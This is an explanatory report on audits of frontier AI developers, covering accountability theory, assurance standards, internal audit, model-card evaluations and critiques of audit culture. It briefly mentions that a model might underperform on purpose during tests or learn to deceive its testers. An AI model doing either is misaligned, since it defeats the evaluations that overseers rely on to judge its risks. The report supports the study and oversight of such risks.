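# Public accountability and auditors' incentives in audits of frontier AI developers

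## Audits, evaluations and what accountability means

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They publish a lot about the safety of their models, but outsiders can check very little of it. One proposed remedy is an audit, in which someone examines evidence about a company against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. In early December 2026 the White House announced that leading AI companies would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

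The word "auditor" has no settled meaning in this field. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, surveys current proposals. Some call for independent audits of particular uses of AI, some for private bodies that certify models, some for a government office that approves systems before release, and some for outsiders placed inside the companies. CDT warns that a badly designed scheme could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Judging whether a scheme does this requires some idea of what it means for a company to be accountable, and to whom.

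### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it has done, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a parliament, a court, a regulator or even a single journalist. This definition is much narrower than the word's use in political speech, where it can mean almost anything good about an institution. Bovens compared the word to a dustbin full of good intentions. He was writing about the European Union, but his definition can be applied to companies with little difficulty.

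Several things that people often call accountability fall outside this definition. A company that posts documents on its website is transparent, but no particular body has examined them or can demand answers about them. Consulting the public before a decision is participation, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. Ordering a company to do something is control, and the company may not have to explain anything.

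Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences; some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, even if none follow in a given case, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. He counts informal consequences such as damaging publicity, and he does not require the forum to impose them itself. An ombudsman or a public audit office can expose waste and suggest improvements, but parliament has to put pressure on the minister. Similarly, an outside auditor of an AI company will usually be able to investigate and report but will depend on someone else to act.

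The obligation to explain is a harder case. Bovens accepts that actors can impose it on themselves, and he gives voluntary audits as an example. But he also says that an actor must not be free to give whatever account it likes. A developer that chooses its auditor's questions, or that can drop the audit next year, comes close to having that freedom.

Bovens also points out that different forums want different information and apply different standards, so an organisation may satisfy one and fail another. Investors in an AI company want to know whether a safety failure could destroy the value of their investment, and they can sell their shares. Business customers care whether the product works and whether it exposes them to lawsuits, and they can buy from a competitor. A regulator asks whether the company has obeyed a particular law. An epidemic started with a model's help could harm members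 of the public who have never bought anything from the company. They have to act through elected representatives, courts, the press and campaigning groups. Bovens doubts how much citizens' groups can do, because they often lack the power to judge or sanction, and the public at large is hardly a body that a company can report to and argue with.

An audit designed for one of these forums may serve another badly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal with more than forty authors, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give two main reasons for auditing developers: better safety, and more confident investment and deployment. They concede that the two sometimes call for different designs. They list accountability for creating risk among the additional reasons in an appendix.

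### What developers publish about themselves

A safety framework sets out in advance how a company will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Companies mostly do the assessments under these frameworks themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a typical process in which internal teams first assess what a model can do and then its safeguards.

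When a company releases a model, it usually publishes the results of its safety tests in a system card, also called a model card or model report. A newer kind of document, the risk report, makes a case for how great the overall danger is, given the company's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic issued its first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, with one appendix redacted. GovAI considered the new reports valuable for transparency but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own claims.

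Outsiders cannot check a developer's claims, mainly because they lack access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the AI agents that developers use internally, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the non-profit evaluator METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw reasoning. They also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI. Ordinary readers of a system card do not have this access or information.

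More disclosure would help, but only up to a point. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies have good reason to keep some details secret, because a full description of a safeguard can help people break it. They also argue that much of the remaining detail takes an expert to interpret. Readers also can't tell from a published document whether the company softened or omitted a bad result.

### The parts of an audit

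Accountants have carefully defined the structure of an audit. Their standard that fits AI best is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote for examinations of matters other than past financial results. Such an examination involves three parties: the responsible party, who answers for whatever is under examination (here, the developer); the practitioner, or auditor, who examines it; and the intended users, whom the auditor expects to rely on the report. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), adds that at least one user must be someone other than the responsible party. The IAASB does not count a consultant's private advice to management as assurance, even if the work is excellent.

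The auditor also needs criteria for measuring the company. ICAEW wants criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A promise to "test responsibly" would fail most of these requirements, whereas a written protocol that names the tests, the deadline and the person who signs off might pass. The auditor must then compare enough evidence, of good enough quality, with the criteria and give a conclusion in a written report.

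An auditor's conclusion can provide reasonable assurance, which means a positive opinion on the claim, or limited assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of assurance levels for AI. Under the standard, omissions count as misstatements. An auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence must qualify the conclusion or, if that would not be adequate, decline to give one or resign.

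In the standard, the "engaging party" is whoever hires the auditor. The three-party structure does not prevent the company being examined from filling that role.

The same structure can exist inside a single company. ICAEW describes the case in which management is responsible for the operations and the board uses the report. This is the arrangement in an internal audit. Internal auditors have limited independence. According to the glossary of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, they can often demonstrate independence by having no responsibility for the activity they examine. A separate organisation carries out an external audit, but hiring an outsider does not by itself make an audit external. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, a consultant who acts on a company's behalf and under its control is still doing the company's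 own checking.

### Evaluations, certificates and inspections

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An auditor may use the resulting measurement as evidence. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for measurements of companies as well as models. In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to find a way round its safeguards. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if every attack fails, the exercise mainly shows that this team did not find one in the time available.

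In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes fact generation, such as testing a model, from evidence analysis, in which an assessor weighs facts that come mostly from the company. He finds it strange that writers on AI auditing so often conflate the two, and cites *Frontier AI Auditing* as an example. They do seem to require different skills, since designing a virology test has little in common with working out whether a company followed its own release procedure. But an auditor who doubts a company's test result may be unable to settle the matter without having someone rerun the test, so the two cannot be completely separated.

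In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, certification is a statement by an independent party that something meets specified requirements. An audit often comes first and can end in a negative report, but certifiers issue a certificate only when they find that the requirements are met. A reader who sees only the certificate may learn nothing about near misses or how thoroughly the certifier checked.

Government inspectors have legal power, so they do not need the company's invitation. They can usually demand documents, and their agency may be able to impose penalties itself. A private auditor normally gets access through a contract with the company, unless a statute defines who may act as an auditor and what the company must hand over.

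### One safety claim, checked four ways

Suppose a developer states that it tests every model for biological-weapons risk before release, and that it released twelve models last year. An auditor would first have to establish what the statement means. "Every model" may or may not include minor updates, "release" could mean sale to the public or first use by the company's own staff, and "tests" could mean months of laboratory trials or an afternoon of multiple-choice questions. Most readers will also take the statement as a promise about the developer's next model, which nobody can verify yet.

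The developer makes the claim in writing in its own system cards, which matters if the claim later proves false, and the cards may contain enough detail for an expert to raise doubts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a card should disclose about chemical and biological tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied this checklist to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. All three cards failed on seven of the criteria. Google's card compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although for one test the human scores came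 from a harder version. A card also covers only the model it accompanies, so if the developer had skipped the tests on one of its twelve models and published no card for it, the other eleven cards would look the same.

An outside assessor might instead run a biology evaluation on one of the twelve. The result would show how that version of the model scored on that test under those conditions, and the conditions can greatly affect the score. OpenAI's card for o3 reported a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The older model o1 had scored the same. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it had come to recommend, in which the model must identify all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1.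 (OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference.) An evaluation can therefore undermine a company's conclusion about risk, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the company tests every model before release, especially if the assessor gets access only after the model is on sale.

An internal audit checks whether the statement is true. The auditors would list the company's releases from engineering records, so that they do not rely on the safety team's files, and look for a dated test result for each one. Suppose they find ten releases in order and problems with two others. For one, the team tested an earlier version than the one it released, and for the other, the results arrived two days late. The board would then know that the statement is false as worded and could ask management why. *How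 frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explores how far such a unit can provide assurance beyond tests of individual models. The public would learn the findings only if the company published them.

External auditors would do much the same work but report to people outside the company. They would need their own way to check that the list of releases is complete, perhaps by comparing it with records of computer use, because no later step would cover a model missing from the list. They could then publish the finding about the two faulty cases, if the terms of their engagement allowed it. Much of the evidence would have to stay private, since details of biological tests might help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out of the card, show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. Buck calls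 turning private evidence into public conclusions "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult and expects to change the term. Readers of the result trust the auditor on matters where they would otherwise have to trust the company.

If all twelve models had passed, we still would not know whether the tests were any good. In its statement, the company committed to testing but not to any standard of test quality, so an auditor who held it only to its own words would have no reason to ask whether a test score predicts what a malicious person could do with the model's help. This kind of problem is part of why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria. Even with better criteria, none of the four checks would oblige anyone to act on a bad finding. The developer could test a model, find it dangerous and release it anyway, and its statement would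 still be true. Reed and colleagues looked in the three cards for concrete results that would have led each company to abandon its conclusions about what its model could do, and found none.

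## The argument that audits make AI developers answerable to the public

A developer can pass or fail an audit without having to answer to anyone outside the company. Supporters of audits usually have a longer chain of events in mind, which starts with a safety claim that nobody can check and ends with consequences for a company that got it wrong. The argument has six premises:

1. Developers have reasons to overstate how safe their models and practices are.
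2. Publication alone cannot correct this, because much of the evidence is confidential or takes an expert to read.
3. An auditor with access to the evidence can find the truth.
4. The auditor will report what it finds.
5. The report reaches people who can judge it.
6. Those people can impose consequences on the developer.

If all six hold, the developer has to explain itself to people who can question and punish it, which is roughly what Bovens means by accountability. If any one fails, the audit does not make the developer answerable to the public, though it may still be useful, since a company can learn a lot from a confidential report.

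### How the argument developed

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) set out the first two premises before any developer had a safety framework. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles by then, but the principles were not binding, and outsiders had no good way to tell whether a company was following them. The paper's nearly sixty authors, several of them at OpenAI, compared this with aviation, where passengers trust aircraft because of the laws and institutions behind them rather than the manufacturers' publicity. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and argument. A statement about which tests a company ran before a release might qualify, but a promise to benefit humanity would not.

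Third-party auditing was one of their ten recommendations, but they asked only for a task force to study how to conduct and fund it. They also said that auditors would need enough information and strong incentives to be truthful, and that governments would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. These conditions correspond to later premises of the argument.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) focused on the auditor's independence and on what happens after the audit. They compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields, and concluded that audits alone would probably not produce accountability. They thought that if a company chooses and pays its auditor, sets the scope and the access, and faces few obligations afterwards, the audit might be no different in practice from the company auditing itself.

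Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* applied the argument to catastrophic risks. Apollo, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour, wrote the essay to explain why it wanted to be an external auditor. Apollo argued that an external auditor's incentives are closer to the public's than an internal auditor's are. A company's own auditors may go easy on their colleagues, even without being told to, because they don't want to slow everyone down. Apollo also saw little point in audits if nobody has to act on the auditor's recommendations.

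The fullest statement of the argument is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026 alongside the launch of a non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that aims to make audits of frontier AI effective and universal. It plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become a regular auditor. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, argues that people can support auditing without agreeing about how dangerous AI is. Whole industries developed to make electrical products and online payments safe, and he sees no reason for AI companies to "check their own homework" when makers of ordinary technology do not.

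Many of the people who make this argument have a stake in it. Staff of Apollo, METR and other organisations that assess models co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI's donors include current and former employees of frontier developers and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI, although no donor provides most of its money. Several AI companies have offered AVERI free use of their models. Apollo admits that an auditing organisation might be tempted to lobby for more regulation instead of good regulation. These interests are a reason to test the argument's premises separately, though they don't make the argument wrong.

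### Do developers overstate their safety?

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to distrust developers' assessments of their own models. The first is that developers don't fully understand the risks of what they build, so even a sincere safety team can miss things that a fresh reviewer would notice. The second is that developers make money by releasing models quickly, so the people assessing a model may feel pressure to narrow their questions or approve it early. Competition adds to the problem because, if customers cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, the careless one can make the same claims while spending less.

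Some evidence suggests that companies hold back unwelcome findings. Raji and colleagues cite Google, which dismissed researchers after blocking publication of their critique of large language models, and Facebook, which, according to press reports, suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Neither case involved a claim about catastrophic risk, and two cases are too few to show how often frontier developers exaggerate. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked human scores, which made the model look less worrying, but Google could have left them out in haste or on purpose. Companies also have reasons to be careful, because a false written claim may lead to a lawsuit.

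The argument depends only weakly on this premise, though. Even if most claims are honest, readers have a problem if they cannot tell which ones are inflated. This is also a problem for honest developers, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a favourable audit could help clear a company that had behaved responsibly but still ended up in court.

### When publication is not enough

The second premise is harder to assess, because people with no special access have made some of the most damaging discoveries about algorithms. Gender Shades, an audit of commercial products that classify people's gender from photographs, found that accuracy differed by skin colour and sex. According to Raji and colleagues, the US government's standards institute had regularly tested face recognition for years without measuring such differences. When it did measure them, it found that some systems misidentified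 Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

Outsiders could do this because anyone can feed photographs to a product on sale and count the errors, but they cannot count how often a frontier developer's staff bypassed a security rule. Brundage and colleagues expect outsiders to see less in future, because companies may use their most dangerous models only internally or offer them only to selected customers. Observers will also learn less from the outputs of AI systems as the systems become more complex, and a model might even perform badly on purpose during a test. The premise seems right for risks that outsiders cannot observe, but it is much weaker for harms that show up in a public product.

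Brundage and his co-authors warned in 2020 that even legitimate worries about trade secrets and misuse can give developers a reason to evade scrutiny. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system in their survey gave auditors some access to confidential information, and they rejected the protection of proprietary information as a reason to refuse it. The need for confidentiality therefore supports letting some trusted person see the evidence, but it doesn't follow that the developer should decide what that person sees.

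### Hired auditors and outsiders

Raji and colleagues care about whose questions the auditor asks, so they distinguish auditors whom the company engages from outsiders who have no employment or contract with it. They call the first kind of oversight "internal" even when a separate firm carries it out. This report calls that firm's work an external audit.

An auditor hired by a company usually works to agreed standards and tends to focus on what customers and regulators might complain about. Journalists, academics and campaigners choose their own targets, often because someone affected by a system has come to them. For example, a company that sells software to the police will attend to what police officers need, but people in the neighbourhoods they patrol may have other worries and no contract with the company that would let them raise those worries.

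Outsiders have this freedom, but they also have poor access and face legal risk. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University who were studying its advertising, and the face-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had been watching it. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders' work is not conventionally called auditing, but they think oversight would be much weaker without it.

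Proposals for frontier AI auditing mostly rely on auditors who get access by agreement with the developer. This makes sense if the important evidence is inside the company. But the people who know most can then speak only as freely as their contract allows, whereas a journalist can publish what they find.

### Who gets to judge the report

An audit can fail to inform the public even when an outside firm carries it out. For example, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and defined its scope. According to Raji and colleagues, ORCAA reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue announced the results through its own public relations channels, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Critics said the company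 had misrepresented the findings.

Reporting on frontier models was not much better at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often left out outside evaluators' methods and sometimes did not name the evaluators. They propose a standard report that states what the auditor examined and excluded, how much confidence the conclusion deserves, and the reasoning behind it. The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. Everyone else would get a summary, which the company could publish with the auditor's confirmation that it was fair.

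This would be a large improvement, but it exposes a tension between the second premise and the fifth. Audits are supposed to be necessary because the evidence is secret and technical. For the same reasons, most readers of the summary couldn't judge whether the auditor reached the right conclusion. They would have to trust the auditor or a regulator who has read the full report.

Simple grades do not clearly solve this. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which businesses complied better with food safety rules when inspection results had to be public, but other studies found similar schemes ineffective, and restaurant grades in ten jurisdictions were inflated and inconsistent. Raji and colleagues prefer a central register of audit reports, with summaries open to the public or to vetted applicants. Companies could then no longer use non-disclosure agreements to hide bad results, and regulators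 would learn of those results directly.

A good result can mislead people too. Clearview advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups", citing a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if that were true, it would have no bearing on the main complaint against the company, which was about how it obtained photographs of people's faces. A frontier developer could similarly publicise a clean audit of one model's biological safeguards while its security was poor enough for a thief to copy the model. Apollo calls this "safety-washing". It also worries that a company might do less safety work itself because it expects auditors to catch any problems, or might use an audit to defend itself against liability after an accident.

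Defenders of auditing reply that the problem is the scope of such audits, which can be corrected. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part of a company as a finding about its overall risk. They want auditors to look at whole organisations, including security and the models that staff use internally, and to attach one of four AI Assurance Levels to each conclusion. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception, though nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. They also want conclusions to lapse when the system changes enough to undermine them.

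Apollo thinks that careful communication, better methods and perhaps licensing auditors can keep the danger of false confidence small. That seems optimistic about communication, since an auditor controls the wording of its report but not the company's press release. A public register would also help, because a sceptical journalist could look up what the auditor had examined.

### Whether anything happens afterwards

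*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on the sixth premise. It covers 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and audit work in six other areas, including journalism, civil society, government and consulting. It defines an audit broadly, as any independent assessment that examined a specific system and was meant to hold someone accountable. Only some of these audits led to changes in products, company policies or laws. Academic authors rarely demanded concrete changes, and the word "accountability" appeared in only 14% of the abstracts of studies that examined products, models or algorithms.

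Journalists had the most effect. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, two American news organisations, contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a tool for targeting housing advertisements. Civil society groups often got results through the courts. In Idaho, for example, the ACLU won an injunction against cuts to disability support that an algorithm had determined. Birhane and colleagues found little evidence of what the consultancies' audits had changed. HireVue did say it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

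The comparison is somewhat unfair to hired auditors. Birhane and colleagues searched academic conferences systematically but chose prominent examples from journalism, and two famous newsrooms will look more effective than the average conference paper. Hired auditors may also have prompted repairs that nobody outside the client heard about. And most of these audits concerned discrimination, privacy or surveillance, where laws already existed and the victims could often be found, whereas the risk that a model helps someone start an epidemic has no victims yet who could sue.

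*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of the same research, according to which AI audits outside academia often lead to significant sanctions. Its example is the £12.7 million fine that the UK Information Commissioner's Office imposed on TikTok for misusing children's data. But the Commissioner's Office is a regulator with the power to fine companies. The case is good evidence that an investigation backed by legal power has consequences, but it provides little evidence about a private auditor who can only write a report.

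Defenders of auditing can accept most of this, because Birhane and colleagues are not arguing for fewer audits. They found that audits naming a specific target and making specific demands had more effect, and that choices about goals, scope and communication often mattered more than the details of the testing. They also want policymakers to attach real consequences to audit results. Apollo goes further and wants regulators to be able to stop a company from deploying a model when an auditor finds dangerous capabilities.

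Brundage and colleagues hope that customers, investors and insurers will put some of the pressure on AI developers. Investors can react to a clear finding. For example, shares in the drug company SuperGen fell sharply after the US Food and Drug Administration revealed that the company had overstated the safety and effectiveness of a cancer drug. But Brundage and colleagues admit that market pressure will not work on every developer, because some care little about business customers. They cite Safe Superintelligence as a developer that may not prioritise outside customers at all. They therefore recommend that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, and they see a case for wider legal mandates.

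Even a mandate would achieve little if the auditor had no demanding standards to check against. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that the law generally required developers to have safety policies but set few standards for what those policies must achieve. The sixth premise therefore depends on choices that legislators and large customers have not made or have only begun to make.

### Audits as rituals

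Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, raised a more general objection in the 1990s, when audits in Britain had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. In *The Audit Society*, he called audits "rituals of verification" and argued that they can produce comfort instead of knowledge. Auditors need something they can check, so organisations create records and numerical measures and gradually rearrange their work around them. The audit then confirms that the records are in order. A summary of Power's research published by REF, the British assessment of university research, gives the example of value-for-money audits. These were meant to find out whether public policies were effective, but auditors tended to look at costs and at outputs they could count.

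An auditor at an AI company could find a dated test result for every release and learn nothing about the quality of the tests. The public might then be worse off than before the audit, because it would have stopped worrying. Brundage and colleagues cite research in several industries showing that readers find an organisation's claims more credible when someone has audited them. They count this as a benefit of auditing, but an audit that checked only whether test results existed could have the same effect.

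Power wrote in The Independent that demanding audits were necessary because business and the public sector both tend towards fraud and waste without strict external oversight. But he complained that Britain had stretched a narrow idea of auditing too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability, especially public, local and face-to-face ones. The same concern would apply to AI if a government treated a private audit as a reason not to regulate, or if a company cited its auditor when refusing to answer a journalist. Brundage and his co-authors said in both 2020 and 2026 that audits should complement regulation, but auditors will have little say over whether politicians agree.

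Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, objects that Power treats very different practices as one thing because they share the name "audit". This matters for AI because the proposals borrow from several of these practices. In penetration testing, for example, a company invites experts to break into its computers by any route they can find. This would be difficult to turn into a ritual, because a successful break-in is obvious regardless of the paperwork. Checking whether a committee met on the right date is much closer to the ritual Power had in mind.

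Brundage and colleagues accept that AI audits could turn into box-ticking, so they want the goals of an audit to stay fixed while the methods change with the technology. They recognise that loose standards make it easier for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. To counter this, they propose an official body that would inspect auditors' work, for instance by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It would resemble the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

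Power's objection is mainly to the third premise, that an auditor with access can find the truth. Even if a company cooperated fully and regulators were ready to act, the auditor might learn nothing important about the danger. The fourth premise, that the auditor will report what it finds, could fail even when the auditor knows exactly what is wrong, most obviously when the company pays for the audit. The two premises need separate tests. The third should be tested against what assessors have been able to see and discover inside AI companies, and the fourth against how auditors behave when an honest report would lose them a client.

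## Internal audit and the board

Internal auditors are well placed to find problems because they can see records that a developer would hesitate to show to another organisation, but they report to the board of directors and not to the public.

In corporate governance, "internal audit" means a permanent unit, with its own rules, that examines how well a company manages its risks, though people often use the term for any check a company carries out on itself. Frontier developers already check themselves a great deal, but very little of that checking seems to come from such a unit.

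### How internal audit works

The main rules for internal audit come from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international association. Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board approves a charter that sets out the internal auditors' purpose, powers and reporting lines. The board must also work with management to give the auditors unrestricted access to data, records, staff and premises.

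The head of internal audit, known as the chief audit executive, answers to the board instead of management. The board must authorise this person's appointment or removal, so an executive can't unilaterally sack them for criticising a project. Directors should also meet the head of audit at least once a year with no managers in the room. The separation from management is incomplete, because the head of audit often reports to the chief executive on administrative matters, and the board is only expected to give management its "input" on the head of audit's pay. The IIA treats it as a warning sign if managers withhold records, cut the audit budget until the unit can't do its job, or press auditors to change a finding.

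Auditors cannot examine everything every year, so they rank the company's activities by risk and plan their work accordingly. They repeat the risk assessment at least annually, and in a fast-changing business they may need to update the plan every month. The board approves the plan, and the head of audit must explain why any high-risk area is missing from it. If an AI company's managers didn't want anyone to look at how staff use unreleased models, the directors would at least learn that the plan left this out.

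Any gap between what the company does and what it should do is a potential finding. In the earlier example, where one model's biological-weapons test results arrived two days late, the auditors would ask why. They might discover that the release software lets a manager ship a model without attaching a test result, and recommend that engineers change it. They would later check whether the engineers had done so and report the outcome to the board. If a manager refused to hand over the release records, the head of audit would first try to settle the matter with management and then take it to the directors.

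### Where a developer's teams fit

Large companies have many people working on risk, and they can duplicate each other's work or leave gaps. The Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) developed from the older Three Lines of Defense, sorts them into three roles. People in the first line provide the company's products and manage the resulting risks. Those in the second line offer expertise, and monitor and challenge how the first line manages risk. Internal auditors are the third line and give the board an independent view of how well the other two are working. External auditors and regulators stand outside all three.

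At a frontier developer, the teams that train models and build products belong in the first line. The second line includes the safety staff who test models for dangerous capabilities, monitor compliance with the safety framework and advise on releases. Researchers who build safeguards into a model are harder to place, because they also help make the product. The IIA allows for this, since the lines describe roles and one team can have more than one role.

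A safety team can challenge product managers and may report directly to the board, but according to the IIA such teams are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines". Their advice is part of management's decision. The staff who designed a virology test are also badly placed to judge whether it was good. IIA-Australia (2026) also places the first two lines inside the management structure and only internal audit outside it.

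The boundary restricts the auditors too. If the head of audit temporarily takes charge of a safety programme, an independent third party has to provide assurance on it during that time and for the following twelve months. This could constrain an AI company, where the few people who understand both auditing and AI will be in demand for other jobs. In a July 2026 *Statement of Position*, the IIA revised the model and reaffirmed the need for safeguards when a head of audit takes on second-line work. The core structure is unchanged, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), a summary from the accounting firm CRI.

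### The case for internal audit at frontier developers

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett of GovAI makes the most detailed argument that AI companies need this third line. He starts from the problem that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is.

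A developer's own model evaluations may also mislead its board. Familiar worries are that testers may want to release the model and that a model may learn to deceive them. Schuett also points out that the company may not have tested for a particular capability, and that laboratory results may not predict what a model does in the real world. Internal auditors could question how the team chose its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also hire outside experts to attack the company's security.

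He also wants auditors to check whether the company follows its safety framework. When he wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all committed in their frameworks to pause if safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so staff would have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards were good enough.

Schuett uses OpenAI's board in November 2023 as his example of a badly informed board. The directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information and even lied to them. After criticism from staff and the public, some directors had to resign. Schuett does not claim that internal auditors would have changed the outcome. The episode supports his view that directors need information from someone other than the chief executive, but it also suggests that a board may be unable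 to use its formal powers even when it wants to.

Schuett concedes three limitations of internal audit. First, it slows work down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors could have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the risk assessment, though he considers such a delay worthwhile. Second, senior managers can capture the auditors through informal influence. Third, the results depend on the individual auditors, and few candidates know both AI and internal audit. He suggests hiring specialists in each subject and training them in the other.

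Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. These are only associations, and well-run companies may be more willing to pay for good auditors. The outcomes also matter mainly to the companies themselves. Schuett found no frontier developer with an internal audit function, so nobody could study the effects there. The analogy with other industries seems strong for checking whether a company followed its own procedures, but it is much weaker for judging whether a test for dangerous capabilities is any good. As Schuett admits, no audit methods for frontier AI existed yet.

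### An audit procedure in five stages

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed a detailed procedure for auditing an AI product before launch. They call it SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact (document) collection, testing and reflection. The auditors judge the product against the company's own ethical principles.

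| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and whom it might harm | The product team supplies a requirements document and a statement of its principles; the auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Identify and interview the people involved, review past records and begin a list of possible failures | A map of stakeholders with contacts, a map of the development process, an overview of the system and a report on the interviews |
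| Artifact collection | Check that the development records exist | The auditors write a checklist; the product team supplies a model card on the model's performance and limits, and a datasheet on the data |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, giving priority to the most serious risks | Test results and a chart that ranks risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend what to do | An updated risk analysis, a plan for fixing problems, a file of the product's full design history and a summary report |

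Raji and her co-authors illustrate the stages with two imaginary products. One is a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Its datasheet shows that nearly 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, and in tests the detector works less well for under-represented groups. The company could go ahead after collecting more varied data and making the feature optional. The other product screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so the company might cancel the project after the audit.

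Much of what Raji and colleagues call internal audit resembles the work of a safety team. The auditors may write missing documents. They draw up the plan for fixing problems together with the engineers, and present their findings to the company's leadership and the product team. The procedure includes no separate reporting line to the board. Auditors in the IIA's sense would have to keep more distance, because they might later be asked whether the plan worked.

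With a complete design history, an internal or external auditor could reconstruct who decided to release a model and what they knew at the time. But the 2020 framework sets no threshold for how bad a test result must be before the company stops, and leaves that to future standards. This gap also affects frontier models.

### What developers have set up

In public information up to 2024, Schuett found no sign that frontier developers had an internal audit function, a board risk committee or a chief risk officer. Their boards did have some unusual powers. OpenAI's framework allowed the board to overrule senior management, and Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. A separate body at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could elect and remove some directors.

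The companies also had several internal groups that people might mistake for auditors. OpenAI had a Preparedness team for catastrophic risks and was creating a Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which was mostly concerned with the company's ethical principles. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team had the job of showing how the company's methods for controlling its models could fail, which is similar to auditing. Schuett mentions that a developer may also have a separate team run "assurance evaluations" before release, using prompts that the model's builders have not seen. Despite the name, such a team provides assurance in the IIA's sense only if it is independent of management and answers to the board. It also examines only the model, so it wouldn't check whether executives had acted on its earlier warnings.

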